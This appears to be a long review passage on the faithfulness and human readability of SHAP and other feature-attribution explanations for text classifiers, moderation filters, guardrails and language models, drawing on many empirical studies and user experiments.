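Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more realistic rule in GPT-2, a language model they trained to classify extracts from IMDb reviews. They chose one actor to appear only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. These names were in about 0.3% of the 24,862 reviews. GPT-2 correctly classified 84% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced them.

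They then tested whether explanation methods gave this name higher scores than a random name in the same place, using 1,000 positive reviews for each of four trained models. LIME and their own method, which uses the model's internal calculations, separated the names better than Integrated Gradients. LIME needed 3,000 evaluations per review, and their method needed one. They did not test SHAP.

Some recent studies do include SHAP, but they use deletion tests without a planted rule. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), LIME, KernelSHAP and a SHAP variant called S1-SHAP all did better than deleting one feature at a time. Which of the three did best depended on the dataset and the measure. For medical triage, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness and S1-SHAP had the best sufficiency, at −0.124. A negative sufficiency means that the classifier was more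 confident with only the top words than with the full text, so S1-SHAP's score may partly reflect the classifier's odd reaction to short texts.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports nearly equal sufficiency for SHAP and Integrated Gradients on a classifier of legal texts. Keeping the top 1% of the text gave 0.129 for SHAP and 0.128 for Integrated Gradients, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 over five random seeds. Keeping the top 10% gave 0.128 for SHAP. Because keeping ten times as much text barely changed SHAP's score, sufficiency is probably not sensitive enough to rank the two methods on this classifier.

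Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, prefers Integrated Gradients to SHAP for DistilBERT on SST-2 because it was more stable and highlighted words such as "wonderful". This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because Kancharla judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly affect the prediction. By that standard, a method that correctly highlighted "#1" would look worse than one that missed it.

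*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) uses planted shortcuts in classifiers that take both an image and a text. A planted line beginning "Site:" raised the text's average share of the attribution from 41% to 73%. The method flagged 73.8% of the cases with a text shortcut and none of the cases without one. It can therefore detect that something in the text has unusual influence, but the shares don't identify the line responsible.

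### From planted rules to natural ones

Planted rules are easier to find than most natural shortcuts. The tokens in Bastings and colleagues' experiment had no other meaning, always determined the label in texts with a complete shortcut, and occurred in a sixth of the training data. A natural shortcut may be an ordinary word that is also legitimate evidence, or may be spread over many words, such as the names of news outlets. In those cases there is no agreed list of tokens that should rank first.

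The actor names are closer to natural shortcuts because they are rare and the classifier still uses the rest of the review. Eshuijs and colleagues also weakened the rule by letting an actor appear under the wrong label 20% of the time. Even with each actor in only 0.1% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points when the name contradicted the review. A shortcut can therefore measurably lower accuracy without being the main reason for most predictions, so a faithful chart might rank it fifth or tenth.

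Film reviews also contain a natural shortcut that resembles the planted pairs. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT largely ignored the rest of a review when the review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without the "10", so a method that finds only single-token rules could miss one of the two numbers.

A failure on a planted rule is therefore more informative than a success. If a method misses a token that always decides the label, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler cue in the same classifier. A success is evidence only for that type of rule, classifier and text length. Someone who wants to look for shortcuts with SHAP can plant a few rules in a copy of their training data, including a two-word rule and a rare one, and retrain. They can then make the charts with the same masking, unit and number of evaluations they plan to use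 for the real classifier.

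## Moderation filters and language models asked to classify

Websites use text classifiers to find abusive comments. Nobody planted a known rule in these filters, so we don't know which words a chart should rank first. People tend to judge the charts by whether the highlighted words look abusive, but that doesn't show whether the filter depended on them.

### A filter for toxic comments

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa to flag toxic comments. They used 20,000 comments for training and another 4,000 for testing, all from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from 50 news websites. Each comment has a toxicity score, and they counted a comment as toxic if it scored 0.5 or above.

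| Comments | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| toxic | 196 | 120 |
| not toxic | 118 | 3,566 |

The filter classified 94% of comments correctly, but flagging nothing would have been correct for 92% of them, because only 8% were toxic. The filter missed 38% of the toxic comments, and 38% of the comments it flagged were not toxic.

Dhara and Sheth then explained some of its more confident decisions with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In correctly flagged comments, insults and emotional words had the longest SHAP bars. In false alarms, a single charged word, such as a swear word or a political term, sometimes dominated the explanation. In toxic comments that the filter missed, the contributions were weak and spread out, so a moderator would learn little from them.

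If a filter flags a harmless comment because of one charged word, a faithful SHAP chart should have a long bar for that word. Dhara and Sheth treat this emphasis on single charged words as a weakness of SHAP, but the fault in such a case lies with the filter, because it decides which comments to flag.

They also suggest that Integrated Gradients takes more account of context, because it spreads the contributions over more words. That doesn't follow, since a word-count classifier with many small weights would also have spread-out contributions, even though it ignores context. They judged the explanations by reading selected examples, so the study doesn't show how common any of these patterns are.

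### One false alarm

One of the false alarms is the comment "'Lady' Hillary sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". The writer is mocking Hillary Clinton, who in 2016 described half of Donald Trump's supporters as a "basket of deplorables". The writer ironically applies her word to people like themselves. The comment is still hostile, and some people might call it toxic, but it counts as a false alarm because its toxicity score was below 0.5.

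Suppose a chart of this comment has two long red bars, for "Hillary" and "deplorable". Both of the invented filters below would produce this chart. Their scores are in log-odds of "toxic".

| Words present | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −3 | −3 |
| "Hillary" only | −1 | −3 |
| "deplorable" only | −1 | −3 |
| both | +1 | +1 |

For both filters, the chart starts at −3, adds +2 for each word, and ends at +1, a 73% probability of being toxic. Filter A raises the score of every comment that mentions Clinton, including polite ones, while filter B reacts only to the two words together. The chart traces the error to the same two words in both cases, so it doesn't show which filter is in use. Deleting "deplorable" and scoring the comment again would show this, because the probability would fall to 27% with filter A and to 5% with filter B.

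This still wouldn't explain why the filter learned to respond that way. As with "problems" in the product reviews, one would have to count how many of the training comments that contain the words are toxic.

One can also test for this kind of error with harmless texts that contain alarming words. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did so with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes "how to kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a running program. One of their classifiers wrongly flagged 33.6% of the harmless prompts when trained on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, but only 6.4% when trained on WildGuardMix.

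### Marking unsafe words in prompts

A guardrail is a classifier that checks prompts before a language model receives them. Islam and Surdeanu built one called LEG, which labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and also marks the words that justify the label. They used SHAP as one of the baselines for the marking, as follows:

1. They trained DeBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, to label whole prompts.
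2. They used SHAP to estimate how much each token contributed to the probability of "unsafe".
3. They added up the contributions of the tokens in each word.
4. They marked every word whose total was above a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on development data and used it for all test prompts.

The table shows the F1 scores for unsafe words, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the larger version of each model. The word labeller is a version of DeBERTa trained only to mark words. In each column, the training and test prompts come from the same dataset.

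| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Word labeller | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

The reference labels came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked it why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, so one of the two questions always assumed the wrong label. Each time, they also had it list the words responsible. If it gave the correct label both times, they kept the words that appeared in both lists. This produced word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

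One human expert then marked 50 prompts from each test set. The expert's agreement with GPT-4o-mini, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.54 for AEGIS2.0, 0.55 for WildGuardMix and 0.44 for ToxicChat. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone".

A single threshold puts SHAP at a disadvantage when a prompt contains several unsafe words. With a threshold of 0.15, one word that contributes 0.9 is marked. If nine interchangeable words share that 0.9, each gets 0.1 and none is marked.

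### Plausibility and faithfulness

Islam and Surdeanu conclude from these scores that LEG's explanations are more reliable than SHAP's. But the scores measure plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper notes that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with words that people have marked. Islam and Surdeanu instead use words marked by GPT-4o-mini.

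GPT-4o-mini chose the reference words without any information about DeBERTa, so they would be the same for a classifier that relied on different words. Take the prompt "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", for which the reference words are "hack", "steal", "personal" and "data". If the classifier responds only to "hack" and "steal", a faithful explanation marks only those two and gets an F1 score of 67. An explanation that marks all four gets 100, although it is wrong about "personal" and "data".

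The word labeller's score supports the same point. The labeller never makes a decision about a whole prompt, so it has none to explain, yet it scores far higher than SHAP. The labeller and LEG also learned from labels that GPT-4o-mini had produced in the same way, whereas SHAP used such labels only to set its threshold. LEG scored 66.1 on AEGIS2.0 instead of 79.6 when it was tested against the human expert's labels. Islam and Surdeanu don't report SHAP's score on those labels.

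LEG's faithfulness was tested separately by masking the words it marked with the most confidence. Masking the top three words lowered its F1 score for whole prompts on AEGIS2.0 from 87.8 to 37.8. This is reasonable evidence that LEG depends on those words, subject to the usual problems with deletion tests. The test wasn't repeated with SHAP's top words or with random ones, so it doesn't show that LEG is more faithful than SHAP.

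Research on hate speech usually reports plausibility and faithfulness separately. *HateXplain* (2020), a benchmark for this task, measures plausibility by comparing explanations with human-marked words, and faithfulness with deletion tests. On the HateXplain data, *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) found a correlation of −0.28 between one measure of plausibility and comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the top words are removed. The correlation is weak and negative, so it doesn't support using plausibility as a substitute for faithfulness.

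Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can have serious consequences. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

### Asking a language model for a label

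People increasingly classify text by giving a general language model a prompt such as "Is this comment toxic? Answer yes or no." The model has no fixed set of labels, but it can still be explained as a classifier because, at each step, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 200,000 tokens. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* suggests choosing one of these tokens, such as "yes", and computing Shapley values for the logarithm of its probability.

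A word can raise the probability of "yes" without being evidence for it. Suppose the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 30% when the prompt includes the instruction "Answer yes or no". Without the instruction, it gives them 6% and 3%, because its answer usually begins with a different word. Adding the instruction raises the log probability of "yes" by 2.3, but "yes" is still twice as likely as "no". Explaining the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no" would remove this effect.

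*Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) used LLaMA to predict star ratings for 50 reviews. The tokens at the end of the prompt had the largest Shapley values, apparently because they made a rating the grammatical continuation. The study corrected for this by subtracting the average values for the other possible ratings.

Whoever builds the chart also has to choose the features, which can be single tokens or words, the fields of a form, or whole segments of the prompt, such as the instructions, the examples and the comment. Keeping the instructions fixed and varying only the comment helps explain why the model called the comment toxic. Varying the instructions as well helps show how much the wording of the question matters.

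Some companies don't make token probabilities available for their models. One can still score each altered prompt as 1 if the model gives the same label and 0 if it doesn't, but this misses every change too small to alter the label, such as a drop from 99% to 51% in the label's probability.

### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, avoid token probabilities by comparing the text of the model's responses. Their program works as follows:

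1. It records the response to the full prompt.
2. It removes each token in turn and records the response to the rest.
3. It does the same for a random sample of other combinations.
4. It scores each response by how similar its words are to those of the first response, using TF-IDF values. A score of 0 means no words in common.
5. For each token, it takes the average score of the combinations that include the token and subtracts the average score of those that don't.

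Comparing responses by their wording works poorly when the responses are labels. If all words have equal weight, "toxic" and "not toxic" have a similarity of 0.71, although they are opposites. "Toxic" and "abusive", which are close in meaning, have a similarity of 0.

Step 5 can also give a bar to a token that has no effect. Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the program skips step 3. Removing the first token changes the response's score from 1 to 0, and removing any of the others doesn't change the response. The first token gets 1 − 0 = +1. For the second token, the three combinations that include it score 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67, and the one without it scores 1, so it gets −0.33. The third and fourth tokens also get −0.33. The program's final rescaling doesn't fix this.

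Random combinations reduce this error, but Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that accuracy improved on the basic set only when the program sampled about 40% or more of all combinations. For a 20-token prompt, that is about 420,000 responses. Even using every combination would not generally give a Shapley value, because step 5 weights all combinations equally and Shapley's formula does not.

The TokenSHAP paper tested its method by inserting random words into prompts. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. But when importance was assigned at random, which should produce no difference, the original words still scored 0.017 higher. About half of TokenSHAP's gap could therefore be noise or a side effect of the calculation.

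The model's randomness adds to the sampling error. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same combination of words can get two different scores. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that the contributions may then not add up to the total. In the "not bad" example, the calculation uses the score of "not" alone twice, once for each word's contribution. If that score is −0.5 the first time and −0.3 the second, the two bars add up to +0.9 instead of +1.

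Naudot and colleagues suggest storing each combination's first score and reusing it, which makes the bars add up again. They warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. A chart with a correct total could therefore still change noticeably if someone reran the program with new responses.

### Comparing SHAP with the models' own accounts

A language model can also be asked directly which features matter. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared such answers with SHAP values for four small models on three financial tasks: predicting which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which borrowers would repay a loan, and which finance workers in Hong Kong would let their licence expire.

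Each prompt listed the fields of one case, such as a company's sales divided by its assets, and asked for a probability. The score was the number the model wrote in its response, not the probability of a token. AlMarri and colleagues used SHAP's PermutationExplainer on 250 cases per dataset, treating each field as a feature. This took about 440 responses per case, or 1.3 million for the whole study.

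In separate prompts, they named one field at a time and asked whether its impact on the classification would be positive, neutral or negative. To get a comparable answer from SHAP, they calculated the correlation between the field's values and its SHAP values, counting correlations above 0.1 as positive, those below −0.1 as negative, and the rest as neutral. The table shows how often the two answers matched, averaged over the three datasets. Guessing would match about 33% of the time.

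| Model | Asked for the direction only | Also asked for a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |

With reasons, 78 of the 188 answers matched, somewhat more than the about 63 expected from guessing. For the most important field in the bankruptcy data, both Qwen and Mistral answered "positive", although higher values strongly lowered their predicted probability of bankruptcy. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the answers reflect the words in a field's name, such as "profit" or "liabilities", rather than how the model uses the field's values.

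The results are a good reason not to rely on these models' explanations of their own behaviour, but the comparison has limits. The prompt asked what impact a field would have on "the classification task", not on the model's own predictions, so an answer could be right about companies and still not match the model's SHAP values. A single direction is also a poor description of a field whose very low and very high values both raise the score. Some of the models could barely do the tasks. Llama and Qwen did worse than guessing at ranking the finance workers by risk, so there may have been little consistent behaviour for them to describe. Larger models might do better.

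### What attributions can say about reasoning

SHAP calculates the bars in a waterfall chart using only the scores that the model returns for different versions of the input, so the bars shouldn't be read as steps in the model's reasoning. Two models that return the same score for every version get identical charts, even if they reach those scores differently. For example, one might look for an insult and then check whether it is aimed at a person, while the other does this in the reverse order.

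Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and Naudot and colleagues suggest treating each written step as a feature. If a model writes "The word is a quotation, so it isn't an insult", one could remove that sentence and see whether the answer changes. A bar for the sentence would show how much the answer depends on it, but not how the model came to write it.

The model's written reasons are a different kind of evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that they can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computations that led to the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) proposes CC-SHAP, a partial check that compares Shapley values for the answer with those for the model's written explanation. If the answer depends mostly on "deplorable" and the explanation mostly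 on "Hillary", that is a reason to doubt the explanation. Even if both depend on "deplorable", the explanation could describe a rule that the model doesn't follow.

Written reasoning can nevertheless help someone predict what a model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this with 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second. The table shows the percentage-point increase in exactly correct predictions when GPT-5-mini also received an explanation of the first answer. The top word and sentence came from MExGen, a method that, like SHAP, alters the input and measures how the output changes.

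| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A single word was almost useless for predicting a model's answer, while reasoning written before the answer helped most. But when Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, it still helped by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, such as whether it contained an answer.

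## What readers take from the charts

Hong and Roth tested explanations on another language model. Researchers who test explanations on people find that most participants can read the bars of a small chart. Participants are worse at noticing what the bars leave out, and details such as a word's length or the axis scale affect their conclusions.

### Six displays of the same loan decisions

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) compared six displays of a loan model's decisions. The model used an applicant's age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. It was trained on census data in which high incomes were much more common among men, and in a test set it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

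This comparison included 438 people recruited online, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. After a short tutorial, each person saw seven decisions in one of the displays. The displays included SHAP's waterfall and force plot. LIME's display has bars for the features and separate bars for the probability of each outcome, and ELI5 lists contributions in a table with coloured rows. Ceteris-paribus profiles show how the output would change if only one feature changed. Anchors gives an if-then rule.

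For each decision, participants answered three questions:

- Will the model approve the loan?
- Which feature has the most predictive power for this decision?
- Which features push the model towards "yes" or "no"?

The comprehension score is the number of correct answers. Participants also answered questions about whether the model was biased and how much they trusted it. The table shows the average scores.

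| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The waterfall scored just below LIME, but the questions suited both methods. About two thirds of LIME's score came from the third question, which a reader of a waterfall can answer from the colours alone. Readers of ceteris-paribus profiles had to estimate each feature's importance from the shape of its curve. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of these profiles didn't intend them to show importance. If the questions had been about the effect of an applicant working ten more hours a week, the profiles would probably have scored highest, because a waterfall doesn't show that effect.

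Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between their self-rated understanding and their scores was only 0.33, so each accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

A chart of five familiar features is also much easier to read than one for a film review, where the bottom row may combine a hundred words. No question had the answer "the chart doesn't show this", so a participant could have answered everything correctly while wrongly believing that each bar gives the effect of removing that feature.

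Many participants also seem to have ignored the base value, the chart's starting point. When asked which parts of the display helped them understand the model, 52 named it among the least helpful and 16 among the most helpful. Colour was the most popular element, although some users of the SHAP plots found it counterintuitive that red marked positive contributions.

### Understanding and trust

People who understood the loan model better trusted it slightly less, with a correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias, which people who understood the display could notice more easily. They tested this explanation in three more experiments, bringing the total to 818 participants. The effects below are in standard deviations.

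In the first experiment, adding explicit contributions to the biased model's ceteris-paribus profiles raised comprehension by 0.68 and lowered trust by 0.26. In the second, replacing that model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44. Both results are encouraging because people trusted the biased model less when they understood it better, and trusted the fairer model more.

The third experiment changed only the display, and its result is less encouraging. One group saw a simple version, and the other saw one that also showed ceteris-paribus profiles when the reader pointed at a feature. The second group's trust in the same biased model was 0.20 higher, although the two groups' comprehension was almost equal. A designer could therefore make a biased model look more trustworthy without hiding any of its contributions.

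Participants' agreement with the model's decisions affected their trust more than any of these changes did. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when participants expected the model to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them. Moderators may also be less critical of a chart when they already agree with the filter's decision, though this experiment didn't test that.

### Conclusions the chart doesn't support

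Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people recognise what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of a simple model: its structure, a map of its decisions, a counterfactual (the smallest change to a case that would alter the decision) and a display of feature importance. For each one, participants judged one statement about something the explanation showed and another about something it left unspecified. A counterfactual, for example, shows which features to change but not how important they are. Participants also rated their confidence.

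Participants understood feature importance and the map best, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from these two than from the others. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than people who recognised the explanation's limits. Xuan and colleagues used logistic regression and a decision tree, whose workings are fully known. The explanations were accurate, so the mistakes came from how people read them.

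Of the four, feature importance is the closest to a waterfall chart. Xuan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people took contributions to a single prediction as evidence about the model in general. To prevent such mistakes, they suggest stating an explanation's limits. A waterfall chart could carry a note that deleting a word may change the score by a different amount than its bar shows.

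Professional experience doesn't prevent misreadings. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examined how data scientists used SHAP's Python package and InterpretML, a tool for building models that add up a separate effect for each feature. The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, observed 11 participants using the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 data scientists. Participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed.

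The beginners who saw loan decisions scored well, which seems to conflict with this, but their task was different. A beginner can see that a red bar pushes towards approval without knowing that its length is an average over many combinations of features. The data scientists were looking for faults in a model and its data, and someone who trusts a plausible chart too much may stop looking too early.

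### Long words and familiar meanings

A word's meaning can affect how important chart readers think it was to the classifier. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied this with highlighted text. They showed 50 people 150 short review sentences each, with every word on a lighter or darker red background. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so they were unrelated to the words' meanings.

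Colour had by far the strongest influence on the ratings, as it should, but irrelevant properties also mattered:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, then fell.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than fairly neutral ones.
- Ratings drifted upwards as participants worked through the sentences.

A longer word has a larger coloured background, which probably explains the first part of the length effect. The effect of sentiment suggests that people partly rated how important the word would be to them. One participant rated a full stop 3 because they did not see why it would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Such a reader would miss a classifier's reliance on punctuation even if the chart displayed it correctly.

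Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 English speakers and real contributions from Integrated Gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of sentiment is less certain, because it was significant in the first study but not in the one with real contributions.

The last group also saw two alternatives to ordinary highlighting. One adjusted the colours to counteract the errors that Schuff and colleagues expected, and this reduced the drift in ratings. The other used bar charts, which removed the influence of word length, presumably because a longer word doesn't get a longer bar. Waterfalls share this advantage over highlighted text, but bars are less likely to stop readers from relying on their own idea of which words matter.

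Familiar meanings also cause problems with tabular data. In a trial run for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) noticed that people relied on what they knew about features such as crime rate instead of reading the explanation. They solved this by renaming the features F1 to F5. That isn't possible in a word chart, because readers need to see the words.

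*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. For 64 participants the colours were random, and for the other 36 they showed SHAP values. In both groups, word length, capital letters and the colours of adjacent words influenced ratings of a word's importance. In "New York", for instance, a dark background for "New" could change how important "York" seemed.

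Sometimes the neighbour pulled the rating towards its own importance, and sometimes it pushed the rating away. The pattern differed between random colours and SHAP values, so there is no simple way to correct for it. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations of text should give each word a separate value at all. Waterfalls separate phrases further by sorting the rows by size, which may put "New" and "York" several rows apart. The experiment didn't include waterfalls, so it doesn't show whether this separation makes the problem better or worse.

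### Long bars for tiny contributions

Readers need the axis scale to judge what a bar's length means. Jalali and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on 46 people with technical backgrounds, using a model that sorted homes in Boston into three price classes. SHAP drew long bars even when all the contributions were small, because the axis scale changed from chart to chart. Eight of the 22 people who used SHAP said the changing scale had misled them.

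Suppose two charts in log-odds start at 0. One has bars of +2 and −1, and the other has bars of +0.02 and −0.01. If the software fits each axis to its data, the charts look identical apart from the numbers. Yet the first text has a predicted 73% probability of being positive, while the second has 50.2%, almost the same as the 50% at which both charts start.

Jalali and colleagues recommend using a fixed scale. Jacovi and colleagues fixed their colour scale by dividing every SHAP value by 0.405, the largest in their data, so the same shade meant the same value in every sentence. If one text has an extreme contribution, a fixed scale makes the bars of most texts short, but readers can then see that those contributions are small. A fixed scale also requires all the charts to use the same unit, and the film-review charts showed that readers can't assume they do.

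### Labels that run backwards

Chart labels have been unreadable in some languages. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) examined SHAP and LIME charts for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, all written from right to left. Their classifiers detected hateful or offensive posts, so the intended readers would include moderators who need to know which words led to a decision.

The fault was in Matplotlib, the Python library that draws the charts. Versions up to 3.10.8 put the letters in the wrong order and failed to join letters in Arabic script. This did not affect the contributions. Many programmers used a workaround that rearranges the letters before passing them to Matplotlib.

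Zia and Malik drew 200 words in each language as chart labels and had text-recognition software read them back. They counted the single-letter changes needed to recover each word and divided by its length. A score of 0 means no errors, and reading "bad" as "dab" would score 0.67. The table shows the average scores.

| Language | Version 3.10.8, default | Version 3.10.8, workaround | Version 3.11.0, default | Version 3.11.0, workaround |
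|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely fixes the default labels but breaks the workaround, because the library now rearranges text that the workaround has already rearranged. No error message appears, so someone who updates the library may not notice that charts in a language they can't read have become garbled. The workaround never worked for Urdu, because it substitutes characters that the Urdu font lacks.

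The recognition software scored 0.374 for Urdu even when the labels were correct and in larger type, so its own errors explain the remaining score of 0.344. That score doesn't mean that a third of the letters are wrong. The scores also don't measure how well people can read the labels. Hebrew letters don't join, and Zia and Malik describe the reversed Hebrew labels as readable, despite the score of 0.842. They have yet to test the charts on native speakers.

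Zia and Malik also wrote a package, SHAP-RTL, that draws readable labels with either version of Matplotlib. It inserts the labels as images, which screen readers can't read. The charts still run from left to right, so someone reading from right to left reaches each bar before its label.

### Better decisions or more confidence

The best evidence that the bars help people make decisions comes from *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* by Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020). They asked 796 people to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted Airbnb prices. Each person compared ten pairs of bar charts. Some people saw SHAP values, some saw explanations based on two simple linear models (ridge and lasso), and some saw random bars as a placebo. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

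| Source of the bars | 19 features | 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |

People who saw random bars may have scored above 50% because the display also showed each model's error on one example. Choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, and this group's scores were almost exactly the same.

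SHAP did better than the placebo by 3 percentage points with 19 features and 9 points with 27, so its bars did contain some useful information. But with 27 features, people who saw the ridge bars did 13.5 points worse than people who saw random ones, so a genuine explanation can lead to worse decisions than a meaningless one. Without the placebo group, SHAP's 69.5% would have looked like a gain of almost 20 points over guessing.

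Jalali and colleagues asked people to predict the model's decisions. After seeing one explained home from each of the three price classes, SHAP users predicted the model's class correctly in 15 of 44 attempts (34%), about the same as guessing. LIME users were right in 20 of 48 (42%). After the researchers added explanations of homes the model had misclassified and of similar homes it had put in other classes, accuracy rose to 52% for SHAP and 65% for LIME. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the questions and test homes were the same both times. Still, examples probably help, as they did when Qu and colleagues explained odd words such as "problems".

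A clear chart may not give people enough information to contest a decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP values. The experts judged whether the explanations would let people exercise their rights under European data-protection law. They found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. The study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews.

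The evidence is mixed on whether confident readers understand the charts better. Among the people who used SHAP in Jalali and colleagues' experiment, those who felt more confident also scored higher. But of the 20 participants asked to compare two tasks, 15 said the second was easier, and none of those 15 had answered its questions correctly. Xuan and colleagues found that readers' confidence was a reasonable guide to whether they were right when the explanation contained the answer, but a poor one when it didn't. The good comprehension scores for SHAP's waterfall are therefore not evidence that readers recognise its limits.

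A more direct test would show people a waterfall chart for a text and ask them to predict how deleting a word would change the classifier's output. The "not bad" chart would be a good test case because its bar for "bad" is misleading about the effect of deleting that word. A second group would make the same predictions from the text alone, to show whether the chart made predictions better or worse. Asking both groups how sure they were would show whether the chart also made people more confident in wrong answers.
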